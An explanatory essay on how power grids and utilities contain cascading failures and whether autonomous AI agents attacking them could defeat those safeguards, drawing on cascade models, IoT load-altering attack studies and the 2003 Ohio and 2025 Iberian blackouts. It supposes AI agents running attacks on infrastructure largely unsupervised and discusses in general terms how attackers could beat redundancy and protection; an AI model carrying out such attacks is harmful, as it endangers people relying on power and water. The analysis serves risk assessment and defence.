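# Could autonomous AI agents trigger cascading failures in critical infrastructure?

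## How grids and utilities are built to contain failures

Critical infrastructure means the systems a society cannot do without for long, such as electricity, water, fuel and transport. Computers run much of the machinery in these systems, and people have been breaking into those computers for years. AI models can now carry out long technical tasks with little supervision, which raises the newer question of whether an AI system that attacked a power grid or a water utility could start a cascading failure. In a cascading failure, one component's failure makes others fail, and the damage spreads well beyond the original fault. The backup capacity, automatic protection and manual controls that engineers have built into these systems might instead keep the damage where it began.

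Nearly all other infrastructure depends on power grids. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), a handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), outlines how a fault in a grid's communications network could lead to a blackout that also affects water treatment, refineries and pipelines.

### Keeping supply and demand equal

A grid's wires store almost no energy, so generators have to produce, moment by moment, what customers are using. Frequency, the number of cycles the alternating current completes each second, shows whether supply matches demand. Its normal value is 60 in North America and 50 in Europe. North America has four large grids that run separately from one another. The *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021) compares each grid to one big machine in which all the generators turn in step. It was published by the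 North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability rules for the bulk power system, meaning the large generators and high-voltage lines but not local distribution. If customers draw more than the generators supply, the difference comes from the energy stored in the spinning machines, which slow down, and frequency falls across the whole grid within seconds. If supply exceeds demand, frequency rises.

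NERC compares a power grid to a water utility whose pumps must hold the level in a tank. If several utilities join their tanks, each can keep fewer spare pumps, because losing one pump lowers the shared level only a little. Grids connected to each other for the same reason, but neighbouring grids now share disturbances as well as reserves.

A grid somewhere loses a generator every day, and the response is routine. The spinning mass of the remaining machines gives up energy, which slows the fall in frequency. Engineers call this inertia. Customers' electric motors also slow down and draw less power. Then governors, which work like a car's cruise control, measure the local frequency and push more energy into each generator. In one disturbance that NERC plots for the western grid, frequency reached its lowest point about ten seconds after a large generator dropped out. These responses happen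 without outside instructions, and they stop the decline but do not bring frequency back to 60 hertz.

Regional operators called balancing authorities bring the frequency back to its target. Their software collects readings over computer networks every two to six seconds and signals generators to raise or lower output. It calculates the necessary change from the area control error, which combines how far the region's power trade with its neighbours has strayed from schedule with how much the region should adjust its output to help correct the shared frequency. In NERC's worked example, a region has bought 300 megawatts but is drawing 310, so it is generating 10 too few. Because the frequency is slightly high, the region should generate 5 megawatts less than it otherwise would. The error is therefore a shortfall of 5 megawatts, and the region should increase generation by that amount.

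### What acts, and when

Engineers have built several layers of protection for failures worse than the loss of one generator. Each layer acts more slowly than the last and is meant to catch what the faster ones missed.

| Time after the fault | What acts | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Hundredths of a second | Protective relays disconnect the faulty equipment | Measurements on the spot |
| Seconds | Inertia and governors slow and stop the fall in frequency | Physics and measurements on the spot |
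| Seconds | Automatic load shedding; separation into islands | Relay settings that planners chose in advance |
| Minutes | Control software and operators restore balance | Data networks, correct readings, people |
| Hours | Black start | Stations that can start alone; crews; communications |
| Months | Replacement of wrecked equipment | Factories, transport, spares |

A protective relay detects dangerous electrical conditions and automatically disconnects equipment. According to *Power system relaying*, a summary from the engineering association IEEE, relays usually act after a few cycles of the current, to save the equipment and contain the outage. Relays classed as high-speed act in under 50 milliseconds, or three cycles at 60 hertz, according to the encyclopedia entry *Electric Power, System Protection, Control, and Monitoring of*. The faster a relay acts, the more likely it is to disconnect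 healthy equipment or miss a real fault.

The two purposes can also conflict. A relay protects its own piece of equipment, so it will disconnect an overloaded line even when the neighbouring lines cannot carry the extra current. Their relays then disconnect them as well. Many cascades spread this way, with every relay working as designed.

If frequency keeps falling, other relays start to disconnect some customers so that the rest keep power. This is called load shedding. *August 14th Blackout*, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's inquiry into the 2003 collapse in north-eastern North America, describes it as a way to prevent total collapse and notes that a grid under great stress can also break into separate islands. Each island then has only the generation and demand inside it. Some will have too little generation and must shed customers until the two match.

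NERC's standard *Automatic Underfrequency Load Shedding* requires planners to identify where the grid might split into islands and, at least every five years, to simulate each island with a shortfall of up to 25 percent. The shortfall is demand minus generation, divided by demand, so an island with 10,000 megawatts of demand and 7,500 megawatts of generation is at the limit. In these simulations, frequency must stay within set bounds for a minute, or until it settles between 59.3 and 60.7 hertz. NERC sets no such requirement for larger shortfalls. Shedding load in response to low frequency also does not correct excessive voltage, which can bring down a grid by itself.

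Next, operators can start reserve generators, reroute power and cut demand by hand, but this takes minutes and some cascades are faster. On 28 April 2025, Spain and Portugal lost their entire electricity supply in a cascade that lasted about 90 seconds, according to the trade outlet Digital Substation's summary of the official investigation. In that time, a control room can do very little that it has not prepared beforehand.

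After a total shutdown, operators have to restart the grid without outside power, which is called a black start. Most power stations need electricity to start, so operators begin with the few that can start alone. These stations energise a stretch of line, connect some customers to balance their output, and supply power to the next station. In 2025, this process took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, a recovery that heise online, in *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula*, reported as a masterstroke for an outage of that size. The grid's machinery was largely intact in that case. If a disturbance wrecks large transformers or turbines, replacing them can take months or longer, because manufacturers build many of these machines to order.

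### The N-1 criterion

All these layers respond to trouble, while the N-1 criterion governs how the grid is run beforehand. It requires that the grid be able to keep running after losing any single major component. Under the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017), the elements that remain after such a loss must be able to cope "without violating operational security limits".

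Grid operators must plan for the loss of any single line. Suppose two lines feed a city and each can carry 500 megawatts. Sending 400 down each would break this rule, even though 200 megawatts of capacity would be unused, because losing either line would put 800 on the other. Unless the operator can quickly relieve the overload, the two lines together may carry only 500. The European Commission requires operators there to simulate a list of possible losses against the current state of the grid at least every 15 minutes.

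The N-1 rule has kept many routine failures from spreading, but it covers only one loss at a time. Operators then need time to rearrange the grid so that it can withstand another. The European Commission calls several losses that happen together from a common cause an "exceptional contingency". A storm can cause one, and so can an attacker who disables several components by the same means. A shared cause makes joint failures much more likely than multiplying their separate probabilities would suggest.

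### Controls that do not need the network

Water works, refineries and power stations are also protected by equipment that isn't connected to any network. NIST sorts it into analogue gauges and alarms, which show the true state of a process when the screens are blank or wrong; hand-operated valves and switches; and analogue devices that act by themselves, such as a relief valve, which opens when pressure gets too high and has no software to corrupt. NIST also advises designers to let a plant move in stages from full automation to a mode in which operators do more, and then to fully manual running.

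Hazardous plants often add a safety system with its own sensors and logic. Its only task is to bring the process to a safe state when a reading crosses a threshold. Engineers traditionally kept it physically separate from the ordinary controls so that a failure in one could not disable the other. Some newer designs let the two communicate, or put both in one device from one vendor, which gives operators more information but removes some of the separation.

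NIST points out that people respond more slowly than automatic controls and may have to drive to a remote site to operate equipment manually. A small waterworks with a pump house down the road can probably manage this. On a high-voltage grid, crews can open and close breakers by hand, but they can't balance a continent's supply and demand that way for long.

### Office computers and control computers

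Information technology (IT) includes systems for email, billing and staff records. Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitors or controls physical equipment. Within OT, an industrial control system (ICS) is the set of computers and controllers that runs a physical process such as pumping water, generating power or switching circuit breakers. Programmable logic controllers (PLCs), which are small industrial computers that read sensors and operate equipment, do much of the direct work. In a water tower, for example, a sensor measures the water level, and a PLC compares it with the target and starts or stops the pump.

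Utilities that cover a wide area supervise many such sites from a control centre, which collects readings and sends out new targets. The field devices are usually programmed to keep running without the control centre.

News reports of a "hacked utility" often concern its office network, and an intruder there needs several more steps to reach a pump or a breaker. NIST recommends a buffer zone between the office and control networks so that no traffic passes directly, separate accounts and passwords for each, and in some places gateways that only let data flow out of the control network. An intruder who gets across finds unfamiliar equipment and sometimes proprietary protocols. Even one who can send a command may not know what it will do to the water or the current, because that depends on how the particular plant works. A safety system, a relief valve or an attentive operator may still stop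 a bad command from causing damage.

The extent of these protections varies from site to site. NIST's guidance is voluntary, and only some operators face binding rules, such as the NERC CIP standards for the North American bulk power system. Control systems are also less isolated than they used to be. They once ran on special hardware with their own protocols, but newer ones use standard computers, operating systems and network equipment, and utilities have connected them to business systems and opened them to remote maintenance. NIST puts the life of OT components at 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five for office equipment. Software fixes may have to wait for testing and for a plant shutdown scheduled weeks ahead, so known flaws stay unpatched longer than they would in an office.

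### AI agents and AI assistance

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a command line or a web browser, without a person directing each step. In an agentic attack, AI agents choose and carry out most of the steps. In an AI-assisted attack, people run the operation and use AI for parts of the work, such as writing scripts or translating manuals.

Whether an AI is assisting an attacker or acting autonomously depends on who decides what to do next. A criminal who asks a chatbot for code, reads it, runs it and returns with the error message is using assistance, however good the code is. The attack moves at that person's pace and stops when they stop working. An agent that receives a goal in the evening and has tried forty approaches by morning is acting autonomously. Real cases will fall in between, and investigators who see only the traces on a victim's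 network may not be able to tell whether a person or an agent was directing the attack.

AI can endanger a grid without any attacker. *AI for the Grid*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, raises the possibility that faulty AI tools that operators install could make the grid less reliable. That risk calls for different safeguards from those used against attackers, mainly testing the tools and having a person review their output before anyone acts on it.

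### The redundancy claim

The engineering supports the argument that backup capacity, automatic protection and manual operation will contain the harm from any attack. This "redundancy claim" rests on four premises.

1. Failures are mostly independent, so several large ones rarely coincide.
2. Protection acts faster than harm spreads.
3. People can take over by hand when the computers fail.
4. Sites differ too much for an attacker to hit many of them together.

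All four are claims about the world, and evidence can count for or against each.

The assumption that components fail independently is the most obviously weak one. It fits wear, small-scale weather and ordinary bad luck, but an attacker chooses what fails. A backup controller identical to the first helps when a part burns out, but does little against a software flaw that both contain. NIST makes a similar point about the systems that utilities use for remote control, which usually have a good deal of redundancy that "may not be a sufficient countermeasure" against malicious attack. Records of past outages and intrusions can show how often backups failed along with the equipment they were backing up.

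A relay can isolate a fault in time and still shift load onto the next line. Comparing a relay's 50 milliseconds with the Iberian cascade's 90 seconds is therefore not enough to support the timing premise. The whole protection system has to be compared with the whole cascade, and simulations and blackout investigations provide direct evidence for that comparison.

Whether people can take over depends partly on how many staff there are, how many sites they have to cover, how far apart those sites are, and how recently anyone practised. The answer will differ between a town's water supply and a transmission grid.

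The last premise, variety, is less safe than it used to be because equipment is becoming more standard. It is also the premise that AI agents might affect most, because variety hinders attackers by making them study each site. Tests can measure how much of that work agents can do, and how well.

The claim as I have worded it — any attack — is very strong, and a single counterexample would sink it.

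A single counterexample would disprove the claim that these safeguards confine every attack, but the claim that they confine nearly all attacks could be true despite several. Independence and variety limit how much fails at the start, fast protection limits how far the failure spreads, and manual operation limits how long it lasts. If an attack defeats one of these safeguards, the others may still limit the damage.

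### Three outcomes

"The grid went down" can describe events of very different gravity, and three of them need separate names.

A local outage affects only the equipment or customers that the attack hit directly. Similarly, the European Commission calls a grid's condition "local" if there is no risk of the consequences extending beyond the operator's own area.

An IEEE working group's definition of a cascade, reproduced in PS-Wiki's *Cascading Outage*, requires only an initial disturbance that triggers one or more dependent outages. Some cascades stop before any customer loses power.

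A lasting cascade is one that the system cannot recover from within about a day, because equipment needs replacing, the restart fails, or the attacker is still interfering. NIST uses a similar threshold in a sample scale for rating incidents, which rates disruption at several sites as high impact if restoration takes a day or more. By that standard, the Iberian blackout was a complete cascade but not a lasting one.

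Simultaneous local outages are a cascade only if one causes another. If an attacker stopped the pumps at thirty unconnected water utilities on the same night, the harm could exceed that of a small cascade. Repair crews and spare parts might run short, which would be a serious problem. But the protection that stops failures from spreading along a grid would not help, because the attacker would have caused each outage separately.

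## What models of cascading failure predict

The simplest models of a cascade include only how many further outages each outage leads to, which is enough to estimate how often failures spread far. More detailed models calculate where the electricity flows after each loss and how the relays react. Testing whether protection would stop a particular attack requires these detailed models, and their results have changed a good deal as researchers added more of the grid's protection to them.

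### The branching model

In a branching model, every outage in one stage of a cascade produces a random number of outages in the next stage, and those produce more in turn. The average number per outage is the propagation rate, λ. If a storm knocks out θ lines at the start, they lead on average to θλ outages in the next stage, θλ² in the one after, and so on. As long as λ is below 1 the stages shrink, and the total comes to

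θ + θλ + θλ² + … = θ/(1−λ)

Let λ be the average number of further outages that each outage causes. With λ at 0.5, ten initial outages lead to five more, then two or three, then about one, for a total of 20. With λ at 0.9, the ten lead to nine, then about eight, and the cascade shrinks so slowly that the total reaches 100. Raising λ from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the total to 200. At 1 or above, the sum has no limit. A cascade may still stop early by chance, but it may also continue until most of the grid has failed.

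Individual cascades vary widely around these averages. Researchers usually assume that the number of outages each outage directly causes follows a Poisson distribution, a standard formula for random counts. With λ at 0.5, a single outage then leads to no others about 61 percent of the time, but in rare cases it leads to a dozen or more.

### Measuring λ

The electrical engineer Ian Dobson and his co-workers have done much of the work on measuring λ. In *An estimator of propagation of cascading failure*, Dobson, Wierzbicki and colleagues (2006) proposed a way to estimate it and tried the method on simulated blackouts. Estimating λ from real records is harder because utilities log when each line went out but not which outage caused which.

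Ren and Dobson (2008) grouped transmission line outages by timing in *Using Transmission Line Outage Data to Estimate Cascading Failure Propagation*. Operators usually finish responding to an outage within an hour, so a gap of more than an hour marked the start of a new cascade. Automatic equipment finishes within a minute, so a gap of more than a minute marked a new stage of the same cascade. In nine years of records from a grid with about 200 lines, this method sorted 396 outages into 226 cascades, with 296 outages in first stages and 100 in later ones. Any of the 396 could have led to others, so λ, the average number of further outages each outage leads to, is 100 divided by 396, or about 0.25. Close timing does not prove that one outage caused the next, and Ren and Dobson did not claim that it did.

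Two studies of larger records found similar averages. *Number and propagation of line outages in cascading events* (Dobson and Carreras, 2010) reports 0.29 from ten years of one North American utility's data. *Exploring Cascading Outages and Weather via Processing Historic Data* (Dobson, Carrington and colleagues, 2017) reports 0.28 from 14 years of data, in which 84 percent of cascades stopped at their first stage. At these rates, cascading adds only about 40 percent to the number of initial outages, which is good evidence that the usual protection systems contain ordinary faults.

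Dobson and Carreras also calculated λ separately for each stage and found that it rose as cascades progressed, with each loss putting more strain on what remained. It was 0.18 for the first stage, then 0.38, 0.52 and 0.68, and it seemed to level off around 0.75, although few cascades lasted long enough to measure the later stages well. Most outages happen early, so the early stages dominate the overall figure of 0.29, which is too low for a cascade already under way.

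Long cascades are much more common than they would be if every stage were equally likely to lead to another. Dobson (2018), in *Finding a Zipf distribution and cascading propagation metric*, found that about 0.5 percent of cascades run to ten or more stages, as do 3.7 percent of cascades during storms. With a constant 16 percent chance, roughly the chance that the first stage leads to a second, fewer than one cascade in ten million would get that far.

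Bad weather also raises λ. In the 2017 study, λ was 0.55 for cascades with a weather-related outage and 0.13 for the rest. Part of that difference may come from the method, which counts each outage within an hour of the last as a consequence of it, even if a storm caused both directly. Separate strikes by a persistent attacker would likewise look like a spreading failure in the records.

| Records | λ | Total outages per initial outage if λ stayed constant |
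|---|---|---|
| Dobson and colleagues, no weather-related outage | 0.13 | 1.1 |
| Ren and Dobson, all stages | 0.25 | 1.3 |
| Dobson and Carreras, all stages | 0.29 | 1.4 |
| Dobson and colleagues, weather-related | 0.55 | 2.2 |
| Dobson and Carreras, later stages | 0.75 | 4.0 |

With λ rising by stage, the branching model closely matched the spread of cascade sizes in Dobson and Carreras's data. It predicts how many lines will go out but not which ones. Line outages don't always cause blackouts, and most short cascades leave every customer connected. In the model, lowering λ in the first stages prevents more long cascades than lowering it by the same amount later, so protection is more useful when it acts early.

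### How common large blackouts are

*North American blackout time series statistics and implications for blackout risk* (Carreras, Newman and Dobson, 2016) examined 22 years of reported blackouts, from 1984 to 2006. It found that the chance of a blackout exceeding a given size is roughly inversely proportional to that size, so a blackout ten times larger is about a tenth as likely. This pattern is called a power law, or a heavy tail. If outages were independent, very large blackouts would practically never happen, because blackout sizes would follow something like a bell curve, with nearly all of them close to the average.

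Suppose that one blackout in ten cuts off more than 1,000 megawatts of demand. If the probability of exceeding a given size is inversely proportional to that size, one blackout in a hundred would cut off more than 10,000 megawatts. If the probability fell exponentially instead, only one in ten billion would, and a bell curve falls faster still.

The cost of a blackout grows at least in proportion to its size, while the frequency of blackouts falls only slowly as size increases. Large blackouts can therefore account for more of the total risk than medium ones, and Carreras and colleagues found that they do in the western North American grid. The researchers advise against quoting an average blackout size because one extreme event can shift it so much.

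Local networks have the same problem. Ahmad and Dobson (2025), in *Logarithmic resilience risk metrics that address the huge variations in blackout cost*, studied outage records from five US utilities and found heavy tails in all of them. For four of the five, estimating the average cost of a large event would take at least a hundred times as many events as estimating the average order of magnitude of that cost with the same precision. Planners therefore can't use these records to determine what a typical large outage would cost.

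Researchers disagree about where the heavy tail comes from. Branching models produce one when λ is close to 1, and some researchers think grids drift towards that point over the years as demand grows and engineers respond to each blackout. *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* (Nesti, Sloothaak and Zwart, 2020) proposes, more simply, that blackout sizes inherit their tail from city sizes, which also follow a power law. When a grid breaks into islands, the largest city in an island accounts for much of its demand, and so for much of any shortfall.

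Nesti and colleagues support this theory with US data, in which the two tails have similar slopes. In their simulations of the German grid, nearly 98 percent of blackouts under moderate load came from a single split of the network, as did 90 percent under heavy load. A branching process would have produced many small steps. But the German model had fewer than 600 nodes, too few to reproduce the power law, so the simulations are better evidence for the mechanism than for the power law. *Heavy tails in dynamic flow networks* (2026) extends the theory to lines that may or may not fail when overloaded, and the slope of the tail stays the same.

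Which explanation is right affects what is worth building. If it is λ, stronger lines and better protection should make large blackouts much rarer. If it is city sizes, those upgrades would help only modestly, and Nesti and colleagues suggest spending on local generation and storage so that customers can get through a blackout. We can learn little from either theory about the very largest events. Carreras and colleagues note that none of the big North American grids has ever gone down completely, which could mean that such a collapse is nearly impossible or only that it hasn't happened yet.

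### Backups and shared causes

The case for backups also depends on their failing independently. Suppose a site has two backup controllers and each fails to start one time in 100. If the failures are independent, both fail with probability 0.01 × 0.01, or once in 10,000 trials.

Now suppose that a tenth of each controller's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as a flood or a bad software update. These shared causes produce 10 joint failures in 10,000 trials. The other nine-tenths are still independent and coincide with probability 0.009 × 0.009, which adds a little under one more. The two controllers now fail together about 11 times in 10,000 trials, or 11 times as often as before, even though neither has become less reliable.

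Adding a third controller of the same kind would barely reduce the joint failure rate. If failures were independent, all three would fail together once in a million trials, but the shared cause would disable all three, so the rate would stay at about 10 in 10,000. Making the two existing controllers less alike would reduce it far more. If only a hundredth of their failures had a shared cause, they would fail together about twice in 10,000 trials.

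Transmission line failures are not independent, even without an attack. In the 14 years of records that Dobson and colleagues studied, 8.4 percent of cascades began with two outages at once. If the lines had failed independently, the figure would have been at most 0.2 percent. In 84 percent of these pairs, the two outages were on connected lines or on the same line. One likely reason is that some substations are wired so that certain faults disconnect two lines together. Planning for the loss of one component at a time, known as the N-1 criterion, does not cover every such case, but most cascades still stopped immediately.

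An intelligent attacker breaks the independence assumption in a more basic way. The figure of one failure in 100 describes normal use, so it can't be used to estimate how often a controller fails under attack. An intruder who finds a flaw in one controller can use it on an identical one, so the chance of losing both is close to the chance of losing one. Unlike wear or weather, an intruder can also choose a target and try again after a failed attempt. A backup helps against an intruder to the extent that it fails for different reasons than the controller, as a relief valve does.

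Attackers could also raise both numbers in the branching formula. Disabling more equipment at the start raises θ, and the expected total grows in proportion. Interfering with protection, or with what operators can see, raises λ, and the total grows faster than λ does. If λ went from 0.29 to 0.75, the expected total per initial outage would rise from 1.4 to 4. The published estimates of λ come from ordinary faults and storms, when relays and control rooms were mostly working properly, so they probably understate how far failures would spread in an attack that interfered with either.

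### Networks that depend on each other

Power grids need communications networks for control, and communications networks need electricity. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009; final version 2010) models this mutual dependence mathematically. In the model, each node in one network needs one particular node in the other. A node stops working if its partner fails or if it loses its connection to the main body of its own network. A failure in the grid can therefore disable part of the communications network, which can disable more of the grid, and the cascade continues until no more nodes fail.

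The dependence makes both networks far more fragile. On its own, a large network whose nodes are linked at random, with four links each on average, keeps a connected core until it has lost about 75 percent of its nodes. When two such networks depend on each other, the core disappears after a loss of about 39 percent. The collapse is sudden, with the share of nodes still working dropping from nearly a third to almost none. *Dynamics of critical cascades in interdependent networks* (Dilmoney, Gross, Havlin and colleagues, 2025) connects this result to the branching model. At the tipping point, each failing node brings down one other on average, so λ starts at 1.

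This is probably the best-known theoretical argument that linked infrastructure could collapse all at once, but its model differs greatly from a real grid. The model has no batteries, so a communications node fails as soon as its power station does. It treats any cluster cut off from the core as failed, although a grid that splits into islands can keep many of them running. It also represents only the pattern of connections, not the flow of electricity.

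*Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?* (Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack, 2010) tested whether a grid's connections alone are enough to show how vulnerable it is. Its objection to earlier studies of single grids also applies to Buldyrev's paper. Many network models pass a failed node's load, or the failure itself, to the node's immediate neighbours. But electricity spreads over all the available paths, so the next line to overload may be hundreds of miles away.

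Researchers simulated failures in 40 areas of the eastern US grid and in a standard test system, then compared two measures of network shape with the blackouts that a power-flow model produced. Deliberately chosen failures did more harm than random ones by all three measures. But the measures agreed only weakly in individual simulations, where the correlation between lost connections and blackout size was 0.48 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Many disturbances that barely affected the connections still caused very large blackouts, so models based only on network shape can understate the danger as well as exaggerate it.

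Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014) tested Buldyrev's model directly in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*. They linked a model of the Polish grid to a communications network and removed 5 percent of the nodes at random. Using only the pattern of connections, they found, as Buldyrev and colleagues had, that the networks became more fragile as they were linked more closely.

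They then added power flow and let a control centre use the communications network to spot overloaded lines and relieve them. They tried three versions:

- In one, communications nodes had reliable batteries and kept working through a power failure. Closer links made the grid more robust.
- In another, a communications node was more likely to fail the more power its area had lost. Closer links still made the grid more robust.
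- In the last, losing a communications node immediately shut down the generators and customers at that point. Closer links made the grid more fragile, as in Buldyrev's model.

A control network can stop cascades as well as spread them, depending largely on whether local equipment keeps running when it loses contact with the network. Korkali and colleagues consider it unrealistic to model equipment as failing when it loses contact, because industry standards aim to prevent that dependence.

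I find their result convincing for accidents, but less so for attacks. In all three versions, a communications node either works properly or doesn't work at all. An intruder could leave the network running and send harmful commands over the same connection that lets a control centre relieve an overload, and batteries would not prevent this.

### The dispute over hijacked appliances

Many air conditioners, water heaters and car chargers now connect to the internet. Someone who took control of enough of them could suddenly change electricity demand without entering any utility's network. Researchers have tested this attack against increasingly realistic models of grid protection.

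*BlackIoT* (Soltan, Mittal and Poor, 2018) simulated such attacks on models of real grids. The simulated attacks caused local outages and, in the worst cases, large-scale blackouts. Because the attacks come through customers' devices, a utility's defences around its control systems would do little to prevent them.

A year later, Huang, Cardenas and Baldick (2019), in *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy*, repeated the exercise with much more of the grid's protection in the model. They noted that the earlier work had left out automatic load shedding, which can keep generators from shutting down, and that it appeared to remove equipment as soon as it was overloaded. Real relays wait longer when the overload is milder, so a line slightly over its limit can often carry the extra current long enough for the grid to adjust.

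Huang and colleagues also joined two calculations that the earlier study had run separately, on different grids. One tracks frequency just after a disturbance, and the other works out currents and voltages once frequency has settled. Run alone, the second calculation can show a total blackout when load shedding would already have stopped the decline.

On a model of a large North American grid with more than 5,000 nodes, the original attacks caused no blackout. Huang and colleagues then designed stronger ones. The worst of these did serious harm without bringing the whole system down. It split the grid into islands, which left each island more exposed to the next fault, and forced the grid to disconnect some customers. In terms of the redundancy claim, the protection prevented a collapse but did not confine the harm to the first target.

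In 2022, *MaDIoT 2.0* disputed that existing protection is sufficient against an attacker who knows more about the grid's condition. *Load-Altering Attacks Against Power Grids* (2025) found that a model of Great Britain's grid withstood large sudden imbalances up to a threshold and became unstable beyond it. Large batteries sometimes made the modeled grid more resistant, depending on their size and placement.

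These findings conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Protection has a limited capacity, which NERC's load-shedding rules also reflect, since they require planners to simulate shortfalls only up to 25 percent. Within that capacity, protection turns a disturbance that looks catastrophic in a simpler model into a limited outage, but the grid can still fail if the disturbance is larger. How hard it would be for a real attacker to exceed the limit is still disputed, and grid simulations can't settle this because they assume the attacker already controls the appliances.

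### What a simulation can settle

A simulation works out the consequences of its assumptions, so it is good at showing which ones matter. When Huang and colleagues added load shedding and realistic relay delays, the blackouts in the earlier study disappeared, so those two safeguards evidently do much to prevent them. Korkali and colleagues changed only what happens at a site that loses communications, and the effect of linking the networks reversed.

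A simulated blackout is evidence against the redundancy claim only if the model includes the protection that would have acted on a real grid. When a simulated grid survives, the result covers only the attacks that researchers thought to try. Huang and colleagues had to invent new attacks when the old ones had no effect, and later researchers thought of others. Repeated survival can make it reasonable to believe that most attacks of a given kind would fail, but no number of runs could establish that protection confines every attack.

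A simulation cannot show that its assumptions hold in a particular grid. Simulated relays trip at the settings researchers entered, but real relays may have been set wrongly years ago, operators may misread a screen, and an intruder may have changed the settings or the readings. Models can include such faults, but researchers first need to know how common they are, and there are very few cases of deliberate interference to count. The evidence on ordinary faults is much better because investigators of large blackouts have reconstructed, often second by second, how the protection systems behaved.

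## Large failures that no attacker caused

At 15:05 on 14 August 2003, the power grid around Cleveland, Ohio, met the N-1 criterion. It could have withstood any one of more than 800 possible losses, including the loss of the line that failed less than a minute later, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). An hour after that line failed, outages began to spread faster than anyone could react, and about 50 million people lost power.

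The operators at FirstEnergy, the utility in charge of that part of the grid, didn't know about the first loss, so they didn't prepare the grid for a second.

### Ohio, 2003: an hour without alarms

No one can watch every reading from a large grid at once, so control rooms depend on software that sounds an alarm when a line disconnects or a voltage leaves its normal range. FirstEnergy's alarm software stalled shortly after 14:14 while processing an event. The rest of the control system kept collecting accurate data, but FirstEnergy had no alarm for a failure of the alarm system, so its operators took the silence to mean that the grid was fine.

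FirstEnergy had a backup computer. When the main server failed at 14:41, its programs moved automatically to the backup, including the stalled alarm program, and the backup failed 13 minutes later. The backup would have helped if the main server had simply broken down, but here the fault transferred along with the programs. While both computers were down, screens that normally refreshed within three seconds took as long as 59 seconds to refresh.

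Technicians restarted the main server at 15:08 and believed they had fixed the problem. They did not check with the control room, where the alarms were still frozen, and first heard about the alarms from an operator at 15:42. Fixing the fault would have required a complete restart of the control system, but by then the operators thought the grid was too precarious to go without the system for that long.

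American Electric Power, a neighbouring utility, phoned FirstEnergy at 14:32 about a line that had briefly disconnected, but the FirstEnergy operator had no alarm for it and dismissed the report. A nuclear power station, FirstEnergy's own field staff and two regional coordinators later called too, but the operators still did not connect the reports. The coordinator responsible for FirstEnergy's area was using out-of-date readings, so it could not detect that the grid no longer met the N-1 criterion.

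Between 15:05 and 15:42, three main lines failed when they touched trees that FirstEnergy had allowed to grow too tall. None was carrying more than its emergency limit. The rules gave FirstEnergy 30 minutes after the first loss to make the grid secure again, but the second line failed after 26 minutes. Each loss pushed more current onto the remaining lines, and smaller lines began to fail at 15:39. FirstEnergy could still have disconnected some customers to relieve the lines, but it did not.

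At 16:05:57, a relay cut the last main route carrying power into northern Ohio from the south-east. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force concluded that the relay "operated as it was designed to do." The line was so overloaded, and its voltage so low, that the relay could not distinguish the overload from a short circuit further along, although the line had not touched anything.

For about three minutes, the grid stabilized after each loss. Then power surged around Lake Erie through New York and Ontario, and relays along the way responded to the surges as if they were faults. By 16:13, more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants had shut down. The acceleration fits Dobson and Carreras's finding that later outages in a cascade each cause more new outages than earlier ones do.

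The cascade stopped to the south and west, where dense networks of higher-voltage lines absorbed the surges. Most of New England and Canada's Maritime Provinces were cut off from the rest of the grid but kept their power, because they had enough generation to meet demand after automatic load shedding reduced it. North-eastern Ohio had no automatic scheme for shedding load when voltage fell. The investigators' models indicated that such a scheme might have relieved the lines early enough to reduce or prevent the overloads that spread the cascade.

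Power was out for four days in some parts of the United States, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. Estimates of the US cost ranged from $4 billion to $10 billion. The cascade started with overgrown trees and a software fault.

### Spain and Portugal, 2025: too much voltage

Operators in Spain had about a minute and a half to respond before the blackout of 28 April 2025, compared with an hour for the operators in Ohio, who had no alarms. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a 49-member panel to investigate, chaired by experts from two countries that the blackout had not affected. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) describes it as the first blackout in Europe caused by excessive voltage.

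Voltage depends largely on reactive power, the part of an alternating current's power that moves back and forth between pieces of equipment without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the nearby voltage, while lightly loaded lines tend to raise it.

Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that power twice began to oscillate across the grid in the half hour before the collapse. Operators in Spain and France damped the oscillations by cutting exports and reconnecting lines. These steps also raised the voltage, but it stayed within the permitted range.

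From 12:32, large wind and solar plants reduced their output by about 500 megawatts. Spanish rules required these plants to absorb reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, so their absorption fell too, and the voltage rose. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected because of high voltage, cutting off 355 megawatts of generation. The grid lost those plants' absorption too, which pushed the voltage higher. Another 727 megawatts disconnected near Badajoz at 12:33:16, and 928 more in several provinces over the next two seconds.

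The grid had lost just over 2,500 megawatts of generation in 78 seconds. That was about 8 percent of the 31,500 megawatts of demand that the two countries went on to lose, according to Digital Substation. NERC's load-shedding standard, which applies only in North America, requires planners to simulate shortfalls three times as large. In Spain and Portugal, automatic load shedding started and worked as designed, but engineers had designed it for a shortage of power, and the problem was excess voltage. Disconnecting customers reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise voltage further.

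Other equipment could have lowered the voltage. Spain had shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, but only about 58 percent of their capacity was connected at 12:32. Operators had disconnected some of them minutes earlier, when the oscillations were pulling the voltage down, and did not have time to reconnect them by hand. The panel's simulations indicated that a larger reserve of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. The UK Energy Research Centre's review *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) quotes the panel's finding that more inertia would not have kept Spain and Portugal in step with the rest of Europe.

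Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), maintained that its reactors had worked correctly and that some power stations had failed to regulate voltage as the rules required. The panel found problems on both sides. Several large conventional generators had met their reactive power targets less than 75 percent of the time, and the reactors relied on manual switching. The panel was not tasked with assigning liability.

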